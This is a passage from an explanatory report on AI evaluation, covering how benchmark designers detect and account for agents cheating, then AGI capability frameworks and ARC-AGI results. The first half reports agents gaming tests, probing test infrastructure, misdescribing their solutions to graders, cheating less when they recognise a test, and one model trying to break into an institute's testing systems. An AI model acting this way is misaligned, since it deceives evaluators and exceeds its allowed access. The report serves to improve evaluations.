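Coding tasks can also use hidden tests. If an agent writes its program to return the exact values in the visible tests, the program should fail hidden tests that use different values. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that hidden tests improved detection very little compared with an AI judge that read the agent's work.

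Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis tried a short instruction and then a stricter one that listed forbidden actions and warned of automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Under the strictest prompt, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more with the added rules than without them. The cheating also shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure, which could be harder to notice.

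Rules can also be too strict. CAISI told agents on CVE-Bench not to look up any additional information about the vulnerability, even though it considered downloading the software's source code reasonable. Agents that obeyed the rule were at a disadvantage to agents that ignored it. CAISI has since rewritten the rule to allow the download.

An agent may spend much of its time looking for the answers even when it can't access them. If it runs out of steps, its score may understate what it could have done by working on the problem.

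### Testing the scorer with an agent that does nothing

Before using a benchmark, designers can run an agent that takes no action and see what it scores. Suppose an agent has to handle requests to change flight bookings, and the scorer compares the final bookings with the correct ones. If company rules require the agent to refuse 30 of 100 requests, an agent that does nothing will pass all 30. Designers can fix this by also checking that the agent told the customer why it refused. They can run similar tests with agents that act at random or submit empty files. Designers should also submit correct solutions to check that the scorer accepts them.

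Zhu and colleagues introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in 2025. It covers task validity (a task requires the ability it is supposed to test) and outcome validity (the score correctly shows whether the agent succeeded). Wang and colleagues report that Zhu's team inspected benchmarks by hand and found performance overestimated by up to 100%. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by ddkang, reports that CVE-Bench's designers used the checklist to revise their benchmark, and that two of the fixes lowered agents' success rates.

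A checklist's results depend on who fills it in, and every new version of a benchmark needs another review. Wang and colleagues wrote their own list of 30 yes-or-no questions but built BenchJack because manual reviews take so much work. Passive agents reveal only flaws that require no effort to exploit, so a benchmark that correctly gives them zero may still give a perfect score to an agent that tampers with the results.

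### Reviewing transcripts

The defences described so far work before or during a run, but evaluators can also look for cheating afterwards in the transcript, the full record of what an agent wrote and did. Reading thousands of long transcripts by hand is rarely practical, so evaluators use language models to find suspicious ones.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system with three reviewer models. Each model receives the transcript, the score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat, with examples of what does and doesn't count. The model reports any cheating it finds, points to the relevant messages and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI averages the ratings and counts a detection if the average is at least 5.

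At first, the reviewers had trouble telling whether an agent had completed its task, and they mistook legitimate solutions for cheating, especially in Cybench, where designers hide the strings in many different ways. Showing them the intended solutions made them much more reliable. However, this requires someone to have written down a solution, and an agent that finds a new but legitimate one may still look suspicious.

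Even a fairly accurate reviewer produces many false accusations when cheating is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs contain cheating, and a reviewer catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the honest runs, or about 20. More than two-thirds of the flagged runs would be honest, so people need to check every flagged run before anyone changes a score.

Missed cases are harder to count because no one has identified them. Gabor and colleagues found their AI judge highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous, but that is little evidence of how well it catches subtle cases. An agent's own account can also mislead a reviewer. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, at first thought that the AI graders had wrongly accused Claude Fable 5.2 of cheating, because its explanations seemed honest. peralice then looked more closely and found that the model had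 described its solutions as using different numbers from those in its code.

AISI found that asking models whether they had cheated was unreliable too. The models often failed to mention it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their private reasoning was not enough either, because many models cheated without reasoning about it. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. Reviewers therefore have to check what an agent did as well as what it wrote. AI systems did this poorly in Xu and Gao's experiment on finding planted errors.

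Designers can make some cheating easier to detect by planting an opportunity for it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) adds known exploits to text games so that ordinary software can check whether an agent used one. This avoids the errors AI reviewers make but detects only the planted exploits.

A model might also behave better when it recognises a test. In a quick, tentative experiment, peralice added a line to a task with a planted shortcut, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Claude Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. A model that rarely cheats in an obvious test may therefore cheat more elsewhere.

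### Counting invalid runs

Once evaluators have found runs in which an agent cheated, they have to decide whether to count them as failures, discard them or accept them as successes. This choice can greatly change the result.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures an agent's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that the agent completes in half of its attempts. METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

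| Treatment of cheated runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding runs left METR without data on several long tasks that were important for the estimate.

Discarding cheated runs can skew an agent's score because it usually removes more hard tasks than easy ones. For example, suppose an agent attempts 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. It solves 40 of the easy tasks honestly and fails 10. Of the hard tasks, it solves 5 honestly, fails 25 and cheats on 20. Its score is 65% if cheating counts as success and 45% if it counts as failure. Discarding the cheated runs leaves 45 successes in 80 runs, or 56%, but only 30 of those runs are on hard tasks. If the easy and hard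 groups still have equal weight after the cheated runs are discarded, the score is the average of 80% (40 of 50) and 17% (5 of 30), or about 48%.

Even 48% may be too high, because the agent may have cheated on the tasks it was least able to solve. Counting cheated runs as failures may make the score too low, since the agent might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Evaluators can show this uncertainty by publishing all versions of the score, along with the number of invalid runs at each level of difficulty. Rerunning the affected tasks with the loophole closed would be better, if the budget allows.

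### Lessons for capability tests

Most of the benchmarks in these studies measure success at practical work, such as fixing software. For a capability test, the risk of gaming depends largely on what the agent can access. An agent limited to ARC-AGI-3's seven actions cannot read or change files. A harness that lets the agent run code may restore the risk if that code can access the program that runs the game.

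Capability tests often also need to keep part of the environment's state hidden from the agent. If the program that scrambles a Rubik's cube left its list of moves in a readable file, an agent could reverse them and solve the cube without any planning. In a memory test, an agent could read a log of past screens instead of remembering them. Designers should make such records as inaccessible to the agent as the scoring program.

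Cheating can distort a capability estimate more than it distorts an average score. If 2% of runs are successful cheats and they all fall among the hardest tenth of the tasks, they make up 20% of the runs there. Results on hard tasks show where an agent's ability runs out, so a few false successes can change the estimate a lot, as happened with METR's time horizons. If only the memory tasks have a leak, a capability profile will make the agent's memory look better than it is.

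Impossible tasks are particularly easy to add to capability tests. In the Behaviour Suite's memory test, the agent has to report whether a cue was −1 or +1. Designers could include trials that never show the cue, on which the agent should be right about half the time. A much higher success rate would reveal a leak, even if the transcript showed no sign of one. Designers should secure the environment before trying this. AISI once gave a model an impossible task by mistake, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems.

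## Can capability scores describe a whole system and predict its work?

Even when each test of memory, planning or perception is sound, judging a whole system requires combining the results. Anyone who wants to use the system also needs to know whether those results predict success at real work.

Two recent frameworks, both offered as measures of progress towards AGI, try to cover the full range of human mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and gives each system a score from 0% to 100%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a capability profile with no total score. Ryan Burnell also led the 2023 paper that criticised overall scores.

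### Two lists of ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
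| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Much stronger models have replaced both, so the totals are a poor guide to current systems. The framework specifies tasks and gives example questions but has no fixed question set. Anyone can grade a system by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals.

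A score of 57% also doesn't mean 57% of an ordinary person's ability. Full marks require mastery of everything on the list, including calculus and the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride. Many well-educated adults would lose points on both.

DeepMind's list of ten abilities draws on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as psychological testing. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of the others.

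The two lists divide the mind differently. Speed makes up a tenth of Hendrycks and colleagues' score. DeepMind leaves speed out of the profile because it depends partly on hardware, and recommends measuring it separately. Theory of mind is worth at most 2 of the 100 points in Hendrycks and colleagues' score, but it is a main part of social cognition in DeepMind's list.

DeepMind's human comparison is more exact. Testers would give the same private tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each ability, the system's score would be the percentage of these adults it outperforms.

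So far this is mostly a plan. The paper's three profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks inadequate, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition to create better ones on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. The competition offered $200,000 and ran until 16 April 2026, according to Liora's *Google DeepMind reveals cognitive framework to finally measure AGI*.

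The frameworks also differ over tools. DeepMind would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and is neutral about how the system gets its results. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "contortion" when a long context window makes up for missing long-term memory, or web search for unreliable recall. But their example questions don't always show whether a system has a capability or is compensating for its absence. For example, a model asked to recall the user's grocery list could answer correctly either because it had learned the list or by searching a log of old conversations.

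### Averages and minimums

Hendrycks and colleagues calculate a system's overall score by averaging its scores for ten abilities. They warn that this overall score can mislead. For example, a system could score 90% overall but 0% for long-term memory storage, if it scored 100% for the other nine abilities. The table compares this system with one that scores 80% for every ability.

| | Nine abilities | Memory storage | Average | Minimum |
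|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| System B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A has the higher average score, and B has the higher minimum. A is probably the better choice for translating separate documents, and B for a project in which the agent has to build on what it learned last week.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging scores implies one ability can make up for the complete absence of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes a similar point about a system that earns 9 of the 100 points for speed but can't retain anything between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues use an average, but they compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, an analogy that fits using the lowest score better.

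If a system's overall score were its lowest ability score, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero because neither can store long-term memories, and the score would show none of the progress between them. The lowest of several estimates also tends to be too low. If a system's true level were 70 for all ten abilities, and each estimate had a typical error of 5 points, the lowest would average about 62. A rule between the two extremes, like the one Prunty and colleagues used for their profiles, would penalise a severe weakness without ignoring everything else.

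DeepMind doesn't combine the scores into a total, but its milestones depend on a system's lowest score. One milestone requires scoring above the human median on all ten abilities. Burnell and colleagues describe such a system as able to match at least half of the human sample, which is true of each ability separately but not of all ten together. If a system were exactly at the median on every ability, and the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would score below it on all ten. If every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, and scores followed a normal distribution, the share would be about 9%. The same shares of people would score above the median on all ten, so most people wouldn't reach this milestone.

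### Can equal weights be justified?

Hendrycks and colleagues weight each ability equally to reward breadth, and acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Using a list of abilities that psychologists drew up for other purposes also offers some protection against bias. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that nobody can quietly narrow such a list after seeing which abilities a system lacks. It also notes that adapting the tests and choosing the weights are separate decisions, which need to be disclosed even though the theory is independent.

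Equal weights still depend on how someone divides up the abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* with an earlier list of 16 human ones by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*. Without its six physical or sensory abilities, McGrew's list also has ten, but it has two kinds of knowledge and one ability for long-term storage and retrieval, whereas *A Definition of AGI* has one kind of knowledge and two long-term memory abilities.

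If GPT-5 did equally well on both kinds of knowledge, it would score 18 points for knowledge under McGrew's division instead of 9, and 2 for long-term memory instead of 4. Its total would rise from 57% to 64%, even though the theory, the test results and the rule of equal weights would be unchanged.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives half the weight to sensing and movement. A model with perfect scores for language, vision and reasoning but no ability to sense or move would get 50% under its formula.

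The weights within each ability also matter, and few people who use an agent for a long project would choose the ones in *A Definition of AGI*. The paper gives planning 1 point out of 100, the same as "pointer fluency", which one example tests by asking the system to draw as many circles as it can with a mouse in 20 seconds. Speech recognition gets 4 points.

Equal weighting is therefore a defensible convention for rewarding breadth, but not a defensible estimate of how much each ability matters. Estimating that would require data on which abilities predict success at particular kinds of work, and the weights would differ between a translator and a project manager.

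### Are the abilities separate in AI systems?

The human categories come largely from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden variables that could explain why some test scores rise and fall together. These categories describe how people differ from one another. AI models differ for other reasons, such as their size and training data, so a different set of their scores may rise and fall together.

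The evidence so far suggests that one general factor accounts for much of the difference between models. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many AI capabilities correlate strongly with the amount of computation used in training. In Hou and colleagues' study of 54 models, adding the psychologists' categories to a model's general level barely improved predictions of its test scores.

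This is compatible with GPT-5's uneven profile, because a correlation doesn't depend on how high the scores are. Suppose three models score 20, 50 and 80 for mathematics, and 2, 5 and 8 for memory. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, even though every model scores far lower for memory. One general factor would explain all the differences between these models, but it wouldn't show that they are all weak at memory.

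Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that every model lacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, and a score that never varies can't correlate with anything. If only some later models gained this ability, a new factor might appear.

Experiments that change one part of a system give better evidence of whether two capabilities are separable than correlations across models do. For example, giving an agent a file of notes can improve its memory without changing its arithmetic, so the two are separable in practice even if they correlate across models.

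But some of the ten scores clearly overlap. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text and none for working memory with pictures, sound or a mixture, which together carry 8 of the 10 points. The version tested couldn't process images or audio, so its score of 2 reflects that limitation more than poor memory, and it loses points for the same limitation again under vision and hearing. DeepMind's list has similar overlaps. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that learning and memory are hard to test separately, because a system must learn new information before it can remember it.

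The apparent size of a weakness also depends on how hard the tests are. A score of 10 for mathematics and 4 for vision might mean only that the vision tests were harder. DeepMind's percentiles largely solve this problem by comparing each score with people's scores on the same tasks.

### Did earlier ARC benchmarks predict progress?

ARC Prize claims that its benchmarks have "repeatedly identified key inflection points" in AI progress, including the arrival of reasoning models and capable agents. According to The Decoder, ARC-AGI-1 was probably the first benchmark to reveal the breakthrough of reasoning models like OpenAI's o3, when other benchmarks were already saturated.

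There is a fairly good case that ARC-AGI-1 registered the change. It had gone unsolved for five years when o3 did well on it in December 2024, which was evidence that the new models could do something earlier ones couldn't. But the benchmark didn't predict their arrival, since OpenAI had already released a reasoning model, o1-preview, in September.

According to TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of a technology show, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop makes the stronger claim that the benchmarks reveal gaps in capability before those gaps matter economically. His second example is ARC-AGI-2, which he links to the coding agents of late 2025.

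The dates don't clearly support this. If the benchmark was beaten only when useful coding agents appeared, it gave no advance warning of them. When it was beaten also depends on which systems count. The best entry in the 2025 competition, which limits hardware, scored 24%. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% in 2026, led by Yi-Chia Chen's entry with 91.25%.

Two successes that ARC's own organisers picked out afterwards are weak evidence that the benchmark predicts practical ability. A proper test would involve predicting in advance which score should accompany which practical ability, and counting the predictions that fail. It would also compare ARC with other benchmarks, since scores on almost any hard benchmark will jump when models improve a great deal.

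In at least one case, a capability score may have failed to predict a system's work. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The official harness accounts for part of the low score, but the model still scored under 40% with OpenAI's own settings.

According to Faisal, ARC Prize's organisers think that recent proofs, including that of the Riemann hypothesis, draw on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3: acquiring goals, planning, memory and exploration. But GPT-5.6 Sol's record suggests that a model can do important mathematics without being good at ARC-AGI-3's games. One reason may be that someone proving a conjecture already knows the goal, while a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover it.

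### What saturation means

A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them. ARC-AGI-3 is saturated with the Provider Adapter but not with the Standard harness or in the competition, where the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that saturating it would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and repeated this after GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score. It argues that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world because they have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals.

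This position is consistent with ARC Prize's definition of AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. If a system can't learn a game that ordinary people learn in minutes, under fair conditions, it fails the definition. Even a perfect score leaves most human skills untested, so the benchmark was always better suited to showing that a system is not AGI than to showing that it is.

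Saturation can also hide differences that matter in long projects. An agent that succeeds at 95% of steps and one that succeeds at 99% would look almost equally good on a short test. But if a project has 20 steps that must all succeed, and the agents never correct a mistake, the first would finish 36% of such projects and the second 82%.

### Games and paid work

Knoop expected success on ARC-AGI-3 to show when agents could work effectively in open-ended, unfamiliar domains. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, offers a rough check on that expectation. It gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort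 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

| | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | ARC-AGI-3, Standard | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 62.7% | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% (probably this harness) | 81.2% | 41.3% |

These results show that a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't mean an agent can do most paid remote projects to a professional standard, but they don't show why it can't.

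The gap between 97.7% and 41.3% has no clear meaning because the percentages measure different things. ARC-AGI-3 compares an agent's efficiency with that of untrained people who finished a level, while the Remote Labor Index compares an agent's finished work with a professional's. A typical person might do well at the games but fail most of the projects for lack of training.

The agents also used different tools and harnesses, and their jobs varied in length. An agent that explores and plans well might still fail a project because it lacks specialist knowledge, mishandles a file or misjudges what the client wants.

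In the table, the Standard harness puts the two models in the same order as the paid work does. This is weak evidence that it is the better predictor, because an unrelated test would put two models in the right order half the time. Scores on both benchmarks rose sharply during 2026, but this is also weak evidence of a link, since models improved at many things that year.

A more controlled test would run many models on both benchmarks under matched conditions. Researchers would rate how much exploration each project requires, what knowledge it requires, and how long it is. If ARC-AGI-3 measures something specific, its scores should predict success better on projects that need exploration than on others, even among models with the same general ability. ADeLe's ratings predicted success on individual questions in a similar way, but freelance projects are much longer and less well defined.

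Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score doesn't directly predict automation. Burnell and colleagues expect each of their ten abilities to matter for practical work but acknowledge that evidence for this is still missing. They recommend using cognitive tests to explain a system's failures and realistic trials of the actual job to decide whether to deploy it.

### ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that the benchmark will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require a system to create new ideas, not just apply known ones. After GPT-6 Astra's results in September, ARC Prize said it was considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*,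 describe ARC-AGI-4 as a benchmark of open-ended innovation.

Invention will be harder to score than games with definite goals. Burnell and colleagues left creativity out of their ten abilities partly because it is hard to score. People commonly expect a creative result to be both new and good. Judgements of quality are subjective and vary between fields, and novelty is hard to establish because a similar idea may appear in the model's training data.

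A task with a measurable result, such as designing a faster algorithm, would avoid some of the subjectivity. But an agent might improve the result by searching through variations of known methods. The human baseline may also need to change, because untrained people had half an hour for each ARC-AGI-3 game, and few people produce a new idea in that time.
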